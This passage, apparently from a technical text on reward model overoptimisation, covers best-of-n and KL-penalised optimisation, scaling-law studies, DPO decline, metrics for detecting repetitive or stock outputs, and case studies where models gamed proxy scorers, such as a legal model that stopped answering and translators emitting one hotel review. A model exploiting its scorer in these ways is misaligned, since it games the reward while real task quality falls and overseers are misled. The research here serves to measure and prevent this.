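Quality does not have to fall from the start, as it does in the table. If $\lambda = 1/\beta$ measures the strength of optimisation and $q(y)$ is the quality of a text, the optimum satisfies

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}[q] = \text{Cov}(q, r)$$

where the covariance is taken over the texts that the optimised generator writes at that strength. Mean quality rises while higher-scoring outputs tend to be better, and falls once they tend to be worse. Suppose the generator can also write good text, with a probability of 0.1 and a score and quality of 2, leaving 0.899 for normal text and 0.001 for degenerate text. Mean quality then starts at 1.10, peaks at about 1.49 when $\beta$ is near 0.35, and falls to 0.81 at $\beta = 0.2$. The mean score rises throughout.

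Best-of-$n$ selection finds the same overrated text by sampling. In the first example, it returns degenerate text whenever at least one of the $n$ samples is degenerate, which has probability $1 - 0.999^n$, or 1.6% at $n = 16$ and 63% at $n = 1{,}000$. Best-of-$n$ is much less likely to find very rare text than KL-penalised optimisation is. If the degenerate text had a probability of one in a million, it would appear in about 0.1% of best-of-1,000 outputs, whereas the KL-penalised optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ would produce it 99.8% of the time.

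However, a training run may never reach that optimum. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) distinguishes the behaviour a method can represent from the behaviour a particular optimiser finds. PPO learns from sampled responses, so it may never sample a text with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing. A scorer that favours mild repetition makes highly repetitive text easier to find, because training can first make the model repeat phrases twice more often and then reinforce longer repetitions.

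### The rise and fall in measured quality

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how quality changes as optimisation continues. Collecting human ratings at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They scored 100,000 pairs of responses with this "gold" model and labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as the better one. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the pairs, then optimised a GPT-3 generator against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

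The gold score usually rose and then fell. One formula fitted best-of-$n$ and another fitted reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(a_{\text{bon}} - b_{\text{bon}}\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a_{\text{RL}} - b_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

Here $R$ is the mean gold score, set to zero for the starting model, and $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$ is the distance between the optimised generator $\pi$ and the starting model $\pi_{\text{init}}$. The coefficient $a$ governs the initial gain, and $b$ governs how quickly the gain shrinks. Gao and colleagues call them $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but their $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty. Both coefficients depend on the optimisation method and on the proxy's size and training data. For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 nats at $n = 1{,}000$.

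In these formulas, the gold score for best-of-$n$ peaks at $d = a_{\text{bon}}/(2b_{\text{bon}})$ and returns to zero at four times the peak's KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $\log d = a_{\text{RL}}/b_{\text{RL}} - 1$ and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence both to improve the gold score and to damage it, so the same divergence can correspond to very different amounts of overoptimisation under the two methods.

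Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies had smaller values of $b$, so their gains lasted longer. More preference data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using four times as much new data brought an improvement, but training for four passes over the same data did not. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence with a 6-billion-parameter generator as with a 1.2-billion-parameter one, the only two sizes tested.

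Random noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall by itself. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then on average the gold score gains a fixed fraction of whatever the proxy gains:

$$\frac{\text{Var}(\text{gold})}{\text{Var}(\text{gold}) + \text{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

With equal variances, half of the apparent improvement is real, and the gold score never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall they observed mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on.

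The gold model is also a learned scorer, so the curves would not reveal degenerate text that both models overrated. They also show only scores, not what the overoptimised text looked like. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a generator might repeat rare tokens because the reward model happens to score them highly.

More recent work has filled a gap in the original results, which gave no clear rule for the effect of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved an upper limit in a simplified model where the qualities of responses are independent and normally distributed:

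$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality, $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds $\log(1+2pM)$, increasing $K$ further cannot raise this limit and only allows more exploitation of the proxy's errors.

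They tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the peak gold score followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely ($R^2 = 0.992$), although $\log M$ fit almost as well ($R^2 = 0.990$). Both imply steeply diminishing returns. Ignoring $p$, increasing the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. The experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed generator, so they don't show whether the rule holds when training changes the generator.

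### When quality does not peak and fall

An imperfect scorer does not necessarily produce this curve. Wahi describes a case where the proxy score is too high by the same amount for every text, so the ranking is correct and stronger selection does no harm. Wahi also reports a practical case in which a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the system's precision in finding defects stayed the same.

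In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) give conditions for the different outcomes. They rank the starting model's outputs by proxy score and assign each a percentile $u$ between 0 and 1. Best-of-$n$ selects outputs with density $n u^{n-1}$, which concentrates near the top of the ranking as $n$ grows. The effect on mean quality depends on how true quality changes with the proxy score at each end of the ranking.

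| As the score rises, quality at the bottom of the ranking... | ...and at the top | Mean quality as selection strengthens |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Improves throughout |
| Rises | Falls | Improves, then declines |
| Falls | Rises | Declines, then improves |
| Falls | Falls | Declines from the start |

The theorem behind this table is too general. It allows mean quality at most one turning point for any bounded measure of quality, but some measures give two. For example, if quality is 1 between the 50th and 80th percentiles of score and above the 99.9th, and 0 everywhere else, mean quality under best-of-$n$ is $0.8^n - 0.5^n + 1 - 0.999^n$. It rises from 0.30 at $n = 1$ to 0.39 at $n = 2$, falls to 0.03 at $n = 20$, and recovers to 0.63 at $n = 1{,}000$.

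The classification is sound when quality changes direction at most once across the ranking, although the peak may lie below $n = 1$, in which case users see only the decline. Under strong selection, the outcome depends on the highest-scoring texts. A scorer that scores 99.9% of the generator's output correctly can still cause a collapse if the remaining 0.1% is degenerate and gets the highest scores.

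### Extreme errors in the score

Kwa and colleagues asked whether limiting KL divergence from the starting model can guarantee a good result. They write the proxy score as true quality plus an error, and show that the answer depends on how often very large errors occur. Suppose the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Then some generators earn an arbitrarily high mean score while their KL divergence from the starting model stays arbitrarily small, and their text may be no better than that model's.

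Suppose the original generator's chance of scoring above $t$ is $1/t^3$, and a new generator scores above 1,000 in 1% of its outputs. Those outputs add at least ten points to the mean score, but the KL divergence from the original is only about 0.15 nats. If the new generator instead scores above a million in 0.001% of its outputs, they still add at least ten points, but the divergence drops to about 0.0003 nats. A KL penalty hardly discourages this, because the generator changes so little of its output.

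The theorem shows that such generators exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that training would increase both the score and the KL divergence. They also found little sign of heavy tails in the two reward models they tested. Scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chatbot looked light-tailed, though one reward model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. A wider search could still find extreme scores. Zhang and colleagues later found gibberish that far outscored GPT-5's answers, although this doesn't show how common such scores are.

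Optimisation can still reduce quality when the scorer's errors are light-tailed. The scores in the first example never exceeded 3, yet quality collapsed because the largest error always came with the worst text. If light-tailed errors are also independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes mean quality rise without limit.

A scorer can fail even if it is right on average at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues describe one that is exact for very good and very bad outputs but noisy for middling ones. If the noise is large enough, nearly all the highest scores belong to middling outputs whose errors happen to raise their scores, so selecting for higher and higher scores eventually yields outputs of average quality. They suggest that this kind of dependence between error and quality explains why Gao and colleagues saw a decline.

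### The same pattern in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model for the generator to exploit, but its results can deteriorate in the same way. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, which has a logistic loss, and two related methods, IPO, which has a quadratic loss, and SLiC, which has a hinge loss. GPT-4 compared the summaries with those in the dataset.

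As the allowed KL divergence grew, the models' win rate rose and then fell. When the constraint was loose, most runs did best after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated soonest, and IPO was less prone to the problem than the other two methods. The reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$, the shape found for best-of-$n$, fitted about as well.

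Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy in telling chosen from rejected responses had a clear relationship with the win rate, so the loss was not a useful warning sign of the decline. Correcting for DPO's known length bias changed the course of the decline but did not prevent it.

Rafailov and colleagues explain the decline by the loss's failure to determine how probable responses outside the preference pairs should be. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the first is preferred to the second in one pair but the second to the first in another. If all three start out equally probable, the loss is lowest whenever the first two remain as probable as each other. A generator that splits its output evenly between those two achieves this, but so does one that almost always writes the third response, which appears in no pair.

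In a small artificial task with one preference pair, networks trained by all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the training data. The loss does not determine whether those sequences are good or bad. The experiment shows one way DPO can produce unseen text, but it does not show that this text will be degenerate in a full-sized language model.

### KL penalties and early stopping

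The simplest remedy is to optimise less. A larger $\beta$ does this during training, but it suppresses improvements as well as errors. In the three-text example, $\beta = 1$ keeps degenerate text below 1% of output, but achieves only about a third of the best possible gain in quality.

In Gao and colleagues' runs, the KL penalty worked much like early stopping. At any given KL divergence, it raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings. The penalty's advantage is that it needs no new judgements of quality during training.

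Early stopping requires people or an independent scorer to judge samples during training, because neither the proxy score nor the DPO loss shows when quality has peaked. Quality can peak early, as it did in the DPO runs, so checking only at the end of each pass through the data may miss the peak.

Khalaf and colleagues soften best-of-$n$ selection by choosing among the $n$ candidates at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$. They set $\lambda$ using a sample of outputs whose true quality is known. In a test on 60,000 responses where the proxy and the true reward disagreed only on the top 5%, tuned selection achieved roughly 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-$n$ from about $n = 50$. The researchers built this disagreement into the test, so the gain may differ in practice.

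Another option is to stop, collect new preferences on the generator's current output and train a new reward model. Each round requires a new set of labels. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run into $k$ rounds would add $b_{\text{RL}}\,d \log k$ to the final gold score, or $1.39\,b_{\text{RL}}\,d$ for four rounds, if the same formula holds in each round and the distances $d$ add up. They did not test this prediction.

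### Constraints on combined reward models

Stopping early is harder when the reward combines several scorers, because each may stop being useful at a different point. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues studied this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2024), using GPT-2 models that wrote the next line of a conversation. One scorer measured how closely a reply's wording matched a reference reply. The other was a classifier that checked whether the two had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information.

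The researchers first optimised each score separately and found its "proxy point", the value at which results on an independent evaluation began to decline. Because the scores were correlated, the best pair of values for both scores together differed from the two separate proxy points, so limits set separately would have been wrong.

Their method makes these values targets. In one version, the generator stays as close as possible to the starting model while meeting every target:

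$$\min_\pi\; D_{\text{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_i] = \theta_i \;\text{ for each scorer } i$$

Here $r_i$ is the score from scorer $i$ and $\theta_i$ is its target. Training raises a scorer's weight when its mean score is below the target and lowers the weight when the mean is above it. Another version stops rewarding a score once it reaches its target, but the score may keep rising as the generator improves on the others.

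Moskovitz and colleagues report that keeping each score within its useful range improved evaluation results, but the evaluation averaged automatic measures of wording and diversity and included no human ratings. The first version of the method needs several complete training runs to find the targets. A later version searches for them within a single run but still requires the independent evaluation to check quality. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the approach to a single learned reward model and uses the most cautious target from several runs.

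With one scorer, the solution is again an exponentially tilted distribution, so the constraint automatically chooses $\beta$. It limits the average score, but the model can still produce individual overrated texts. In the two-text example, with a target average score of 1.10, 5% of the output is still degenerate.

### Rewards without a learned scorer

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, avoided learned scorers when it trained R1-Zero to reason. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reward with two equally weighted parts, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning between specified tags. Simple programs can check both. According to the paper, DeepSeek avoided neural reward models because they had proved vulnerable to exploitation during large-scale reinforcement learning. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) adds that DeepSeek also avoided the complication of training a reward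 model.

Using a program to check answers removes much of the incentive for degenerate text. Text that loops without reaching an answer gets no accuracy reward, and one stock answer cannot solve many different problems. R1-Zero's scores on AIME problems rose during training, which shows that this kind of reward can teach useful behaviour. The rise does not show how much of the improvement came from avoiding a learned scorer.

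Much of what makes text readable also had no effect on the reward. If a clear solution and a garbled one reach the same answer in the required format, they earn the same reward, so exponential tilting leaves their relative odds unchanged. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed languages. For the later model R1, DeepSeek first trained on written examples of reasoning and added a reward for keeping to one language. Wang and colleagues point out that checking only the final answer can also reward lucky guesses and invented reasoning.

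The larger limitation is that few writing tasks have an answer that a program can check. DeepSeek returned to learned scorers for the last stage of R1's training. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), that stage used model-based preference rewards for helpfulness and safety and kept the rule-based rewards for reasoning.

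## Measuring the gap between score and quality

Early stopping depends on knowing when quality has stopped rising, which the proxy score can't show. A useful measurement compares the proxy score with a quality measure that training did not optimise, using the same outputs for both. If both rise, the gain is probably real. If only the proxy score rises, the generator is probably exploiting the scorer.

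### Independent measures of quality

The cheapest option is a held-out scorer, a second learned scorer not used in training. Like the gold model of Gao and colleagues, it cannot reveal errors it shares with the proxy, the scorer the model was trained against.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pre-trained five copies of T5, a Google language model, with different random seeds, and fine-tuned each copy five times on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. The 25 resulting reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs, averaging 71.4% at the largest size with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They then had one reward model pick the best of 64 summaries and scored its choice with the others.

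| Scorer of the chosen summary | Best of 1 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model that chose it | 0.673 | 2.881 |
| Reward models with the same pre-training | 0.673 | 2.631 |
| Reward models with different pre-training | 0.673 | 2.349 |

The first reward model overrated its choices by 0.53 compared with scorers that had different pre-training. Scorers that shared its pre-training showed a gap of only 0.25, so they missed more than half of the overrating. Increasing the model size did not remove the full gap, which was 0.28 with 220 million parameters and 0.53 with 3 billion.

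All 25 models were trained on the same preference data, which is another source of shared errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also prompted PaLM 2, a larger model that had not been trained on those preferences, to compare the outputs. Its comparisons showed more overoptimisation than the scores of a large T5 model trained on the same preferences as the proxy. A held-out scorer therefore provides better evidence if both its pre-training and its preference data differ from the proxy's.

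Some tasks have a correct text to compare against. Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *DharmaOCR*, tested models that transcribe scanned pages, using the score

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{Levenshtein ratio} + \text{BLEU}}{2}$$

The Levenshtein ratio measures similarity by counting the single-character edits needed to turn the output into the correct transcription. Reference overlap suits transcription because a page has essentially one right answer, whereas a good summary or reply may share few words with the reference. Rare failures also barely change an average. If one page in 500 goes from perfect to worthless, the mean score falls by only 0.002, so it is worth reporting the degeneration rate separately, as Cardoso and colleagues do.

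Human comparison is the most direct measure, but the result depends on what people are asked and how their answers are counted. To evaluate *Quark*, a method for training a generator on a reward, Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) asked judges separately which of two texts was less toxic, more on topic and more fluent. On one set of prompts, judges found Quark's text more fluent than PPO's in 28% of comparisons and less fluent in 18%. More than half the comparisons favoured neither, so quoting only one of these figures would mislead. Human judges can also share the proxy's biases, such as a preference for long responses. Many evaluations now control for length for this reason, according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025).

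Perplexity needs the most care, because repetitive text scores well when lower values are treated as better. Holtzman and colleagues argue that good output should have a perplexity close to that of human text. In their tests, incoherent samples had a higher perplexity than human text, and repetitive output had a lower one.

*Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) reports the generator's perplexity on human-written text alongside repetition. A generator could avoid repeating itself by producing random text, but it would then predict human text poorly. Perplexity helps detect this problem, but low perplexity does not mean that the generator writes well.

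### Plotting score against quality

The usual graph plots the proxy and gold scores against KL divergence or training step. A widening gap between the curves indicates overoptimisation. However, the two reward models may use different units and zero points, which would make the distance between their raw scores meaningless. One solution is to subtract each scorer's mean score on the starting model's outputs and divide by the spread of those scores. Another is to plot win rates against the starting model. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) checks whether the proxy and gold scores rise together across repeated evaluations, which requires no common unit.

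Training step is the more useful axis for deciding when to stop a run. KL divergence is better for comparing methods or penalty strengths, although a run that reaches a given divergence partway through training may not yet have the highest score possible at that divergence. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore trained a separate generator roughly to convergence at each penalty strength. The table gives the scores from their held-out T5 model for the summarisation task.

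| KL penalty | Held-out score, proxy with 3 billion parameters | Held-out score, proxy with 220 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.74 | −0.97 |
| 0.3 | −0.30 | −0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | −0.40 |
| 0.03 | 1.59 | −0.46 |
| 0.01 | 1.73 | −1.78 |

As the penalty weakened, the held-out score kept improving with the larger proxy. With the smaller proxy, it peaked at a penalty of 0.1 and then fell well below its starting value in the table. The held-out model was trained on the same preference data as the proxies, so actual quality may have started to fall earlier than the held-out scores suggest.

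### Repetition within one text

A falling quality curve doesn't reveal what has gone wrong with the text. For repetition, the standard measure is rep-n, which extends the rep-3 of the BLEURT analysis to sequences of any length $n$:

$$\text{rep-}n(y) = 100 \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{number of distinct } n\text{-word sequences in } y}{\text{total number of } n\text{-word sequences in } y}\right)$$

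The nine words in "a red car a red car a red car" form eight two-word sequences, but only three are distinct: "a red", "red car" and "car a". The text's rep-2 is therefore $100 \times (1 - 3/8) = 62.5\%$. By the same method, its rep-3 is 57.1% and its rep-4 is 50%.

Researchers often count tokens instead of words, and some, including Li and colleagues, write rep-n as a fraction. Researchers also use two related measures, which give quite different numbers for the car text. The share of words that have already occurred among roughly the last 16 is 66.7%, and the share of words that belong to any repeated two-word sequence is 100%.

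Ordinary writing also contains repetition. Li and colleagues found a rep-2 of 5.5% in a popular set of instructions and responses, and 10.3% in a set made from Wikipedia articles. Text generated by Llama 2 before any fine-tuning had a rep-2 of 47.8%. Longer texts reuse more word pairs such as "of the", so a fair comparison needs texts of similar length.

Lu and colleagues combined three values of rep-n into one diversity score:

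$$\text{diversity}(y) = \prod_{n=2}^{4}\left(1 - \frac{\text{rep-}n(y)}{100}\right)$$

The car text has a diversity of $0.375 \times 0.429 \times 0.5$, or about 0.08, where 1 would mean no repetition. They used diversity as the reward for training GPT-2, so diversity was no longer independent evidence of quality, and they also collected human ratings. Their comparison included unlikelihood training, which directly lowers the probability of repeated tokens.

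| Training | rep-2 | Diversity | Perplexity on human text | Overall human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.2% | 0.04 | 24.2 | 1.96 |
| Quark | 39.9% | 0.35 | 26.2 | 2.77 |
| Unlikelihood | 24.1% | 0.61 | 28.6 | 3.00 |
| Quark and unlikelihood | 18.8% | 0.67 | 28.0 | 3.87 |

The four models ranked in the same order on diversity as on human ratings, but the gaps between them differed in size. Between the last two rows, diversity rose by only 0.06 while the rating rose by 0.87. The ordinary model had the best perplexity on human text, but human raters scored its writing lowest.

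Lu and colleagues rewarded GPT-2 for text that a learned classifier rated as non-toxic. Training on only the highest-scoring fifth of its samples, instead of all of them, cut the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation out of 25 from 3.5% to 1.4%. It also reduced the number of distinct two-word sequences relative to length from 0.79 to 0.43, so choosing a version by toxicity score alone would have meant choosing the one with much less varied text.

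The compression ratio, a text's original size divided by its compressed size, is high for repetitive text and does not depend on a choice of $n$. Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025) explain the effect in *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* with a compressor that replaces a repeated stretch with a pointer to its earlier occurrence. A new token takes $\log_2 |A| + 1$ bits, where $|A|$ is the size of the vocabulary. A pointer to a stretch of $L$ tokens that began $D$ tokens earlier takes $\log_2 L + \log_2 D + 1$ bits, so its size grows only logarithmically with $L$.

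With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a new token takes about 18 bits. If each word is one token, the car text needs three new tokens and one pointer. That is 59 bits, compared with 162 without pointers, for a compression ratio of 2.7. Thirty copies of "a red car" need only 63 bits, for a ratio of about 26. Between the same two texts, rep-2 rises from 62.5% to 96.6%, which is close to its maximum, so compression separates a short loop from a very long one more clearly.

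### Rules for detecting loops

The degeneration rate counts the outputs that break a stated rule, so it can distinguish a few endless loops from mild repetition in every output, which an average can't. Cardoso and colleagues flag an output if it reaches the token limit and contains repeated spans. Requiring both reduces false alarms, because a dense page can reach the limit without looping and a legal form can repeat a phrase for good reason. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) also requires both, so it doesn't count an output that repeats an equation but then ends normally.

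Such a rule misses any loop that ends before the output reaches the limit, but these may be rare. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026) flags a phrase of at least 10 characters that occurs at least five times in a row and fills at least 5% of the output. The output doesn't have to reach the limit, but in more than 96% of the flagged cases it did. The rates ranged from 1.9% for DeepSeek models to 10.3% for Qwen models. These rates are not typical of normal use, since the models were given only vague openings such as "Actually," without the usual chat formatting.

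Exact matching also misses loops that change slightly. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* describes a list that repeated the same phrase on every line but changed the line number and the last word. A detector for exact cycles missed it, but one for repeated phrases caught it. Ginart and colleagues combined a search for any string that occurs at least 20 times with a check by GPT-4o.

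People can apply a more flexible definition. The labelling instructions in *Right On Q* (2026) count a stretch of text as a loop if it repeats about eight times in a row or runs for about 1,000 characters, even if a number or a word or two changes each time. Restating an argument in new words does not count, nor does a list of distinct cases that ends. The paper reports a kappa of 0.88 for agreement on responses to AIME problems, so the definition seems clear enough to apply consistently.

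### Patterns across texts

All of these measures apply to one text at a time, so they miss a fluent universal output, which can be detected only by comparing outputs with each other. Suppose a generator answers each of 1,000 different questions with "The hotel is close to the station and the staff are friendly." Each answer contains 11 two-word sequences, all distinct, so its rep-2 is zero and its diversity is 1.

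The simplest such measure is the share of outputs that are the same sentence. It is 100% in this example and was 23% for the translator with the stock hotel review. Pooling the texts before computing rep-2 also works. The 1,000 answers contain 11,000 two-word sequences but only 11 distinct ones, so the pooled rep-2 is 99.9%.

A verbal tic, such as a chatbot's habit of mentioning goblins, is harder to detect because the word may occur only once in each answer and the answers otherwise differ. Comparing how often each word or phrase occurs with a baseline can reveal the tic. The starting model's answers to the same prompts are a good baseline because a difference then reflects the training and not the choice of topics. Among thousands of words, some will become more common by chance, so any suspicious word needs to be checked again on new outputs.

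The same test works for formatting. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reinforcement learning for helpfulness raised the share of answers containing a list to roughly 50% for most of the reward models they examined. In the preference data, lists appeared in about 8% of both chosen and rejected responses, so the labels showed no overall preference for them. Averaging the scores of five reward models with different pre-training did not prevent the increase. Held-out scorers of the same kind would probably have given the lists high scores too, but counting the lists revealed the problem.

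### A worked case from legal reasoning

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, tracked a proxy score, true accuracy and surface features in the same run. They trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions, using a method that samples eight responses per question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The proxy was a formula instead of a learned scorer:

$$r_{\text{proxy}} = 1.0\,\tilde{c} + 0.7\,\tilde{l} + 0.3\,\tilde{w}$$

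Here $\tilde{c}$, $\tilde{l}$ and $\tilde{w}$ are the numbers of citations, legal terms and words in the response, each measured in standard deviations from the starting model's average and capped at 3. Correctness did not affect the proxy. The researchers recorded it separately as a true reward of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none.

Over about 15,000 scored responses, the smoothed proxy score rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. The next table uses 320 new questions to compare the model before and after training.

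| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses that gave an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct answers, out of those given | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

The collapse came almost entirely from missing answers. In one example, the original model correctly replied "Answer: Yes", while the trained model wrote 203 words about a contract clause without answering. The opening of that response is fluent and doesn't loop, so a repetition measure probably wouldn't flag it.

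The token limit explains at least part of the failure. The prompt told the model to put its answer at the end of a response limited to 256 tokens. The proxy rewarded length up to about 308 words, which is more than 256 tokens can hold, and the average response reached 250 tokens in the second half of training. The model may have learned to avoid answering, or the limit may have cut the answers off. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would distinguish these explanations, but Sahoo and Shenk have not yet done so.

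The true reward was a poor warning sign even though the training did not optimise it. Before training, 50% of responses were right and 40% wrong, so the average reward was +0.10. Afterwards, about 7% were right and 4% wrong, so the average was about +0.03. The average barely moved while accuracy fell by about 43 percentage points, because a model that never answers scores zero, as does one that guesses at random.

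The rolling correlation between the proxy and the true reward had a similar limitation, because it could not show that accuracy was collapsing. It stayed near zero during training and ended at −0.020, which shows only that higher-scoring responses were no more likely to be correct. Sahoo and Shenk also calculated a "regret gap", the gain in the proxy minus a rescaled gain in the true reward, which ended at 1.097. They set the scale by assuming that the two rewards rose together in the first tenth of training. The near-zero correlation makes this doubtful, so the exact figure means little.

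Another diagnostic, meant to detect text that merely looks lawyerly, failed because it depended mostly on length. The proxy also rewarded length, so the diagnostic rose close to its maximum for nearly every response and no longer separated good answers from bad. Comparing responses with one another was more informative. Among 84 responses from the trained model, a search found 12 case names, five of which were *Boxx v. Long*.

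### Sampling error

Accuracy itself fell early. At steps 15, 30 and 45 of the 476 training steps, it was 50.0%, 44.0% and 33.3%, while the proxy score rose from −0.350 to −0.342 and then −0.088. But these figures come from only 84 questions. The standard error of a percentage is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the true rate and $n$ the number of outputs. With $p = 0.5$ and $n = 84$, it is 5.5 percentage points, so chance alone could easily shift a result by 10 points. The first drop amounted to five questions and could have been noise. The total drop of 14 questions is better evidence.

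Testing two models on the same questions gives a more precise comparison, because it depends only on the questions where their results differ. Of the 320 questions in the main test, 141 went from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right, a difference far too large to be chance. It remains uncertain whether other training runs would give similar results, since Sahoo and Shenk trained one model with one random seed.

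Measuring rare failures requires much larger samples. Cardoso and colleagues tested their models on 496 pages, so a degeneration rate of 0.20% is one page and 0.40% is two. For one failure in 496, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.005% to 1.1%. Even a model with no failures on those pages could have a true rate of 0.6%. A test would need about 12,000 separate pages for each model to have the usual 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 0.2% from one of 0.4%.

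## Translation metrics, summaries and verbal tics

A generator that exploits its scorer may give the same answer to every input or merely overuse a particular word. The best-documented collapses come from machine translation, where Yan and colleagues repeated the same training with different metrics.

They started with ordinary translation models for six directions, English to and from German, Chinese and Finnish. They then applied minimum risk training to each model, using a single metric as the score, and kept the version that scored highest on that metric. Each table cell gives the change in the optimised metric, then the change in BLEU.

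| Direction | Optimising BLEURT | Optimising BARTScore | Optimising COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | +15.0% / −100% | +92.2% / −100% | +13.4% / −14.8% |
| English to Chinese | +29.0% / −96.8% | +88.9% / −100% | +7.0% / −5.9% |
| English to Finnish | +2.2% / −51.2% | +83.1% / −100% | +2.0% / −12.2% |
| German to English | +0.4% / −1.3% | +39.0% / −99.7% | +7.4% / −5.1% |
| Chinese to English | +1.7% / −7.1% | +37.3% / −98.0% | +16.5% / −7.1% |
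| Finnish to English | +0.3% / −3.7% | +1.2% / −7.9% | +1.5% / −2.6% |

### One hotel review for hundreds of sentences

In English-to-German translation, BLEU fell from 28.4 to zero as BLEURT rose. The model gave the same hotel review for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences and a version with one extra capital letter for another 386, so the two versions made up 36% of the output. The review repeats two remarks, about the hotel's good location and its helpful staff, and contains the non-word "hilfehilfsbereit", roughly "help-helpful".

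BLEURT scores mostly lie between 0 and 1. The review scored 0.87 against the reference translation "123", 0.90 against "a", and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you."

The German-to-English model trained on BARTScore wrote "Mallorca!" over and over. Its two most common outputs, which differ only in the number of repetitions, appeared for 141 and 137 test sentences, together 9% of the test set. The model also wrote many other strings of the same kind, so counting identical outputs understates the damage. BLEU fell by 99.7%.

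Optimising COMET or UniTE caused no such collapse. These two metrics tended to rise together, while BLEU fell by 3% to 39%, depending on the metric and translation direction. BERTScore, which uses embeddings to match the words of a translation to those of the reference, was the most stable. Optimising it hardly changed the other metrics in most directions.

A moderate fall in BLEU can mean only that the model has chosen different words from the reference. In *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021) trained models on BLEURT to translate German, Romanian, Russian and Japanese into English. BLEURT rose by more than 10% for every language and BLEU fell, but human judges tended to find the new translations more accurate and more complete. This fits the results of Yan and colleagues, whose BLEURT-trained models collapsed only when translating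 out of English.

The metrics also differed in how long they kept rising. In English-to-German translation, COMET peaked after 550 training steps, BARTScore after 1,950 and BLEURT after 5,750. Early in the BLEURT run, COMET and UniTE also improved, although BLEU and BERTScore fell slightly. Stopping then would have avoided the collapse, but the version selected, which had the highest BLEURT score, had already collapsed.

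### Why BLEURT and BARTScore failed

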